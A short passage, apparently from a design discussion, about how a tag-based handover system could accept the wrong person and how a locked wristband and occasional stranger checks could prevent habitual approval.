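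If the recipient keeps the tag in his coat pocket and lends someone the coat, the seeker and the tag reader could both accept the wrong person. The user might then approve the handover out of habit. The programme could prevent the mix-up by putting the tag on a locked wristband, and test for habitual approval by occasionally showing the user a stranger during training.
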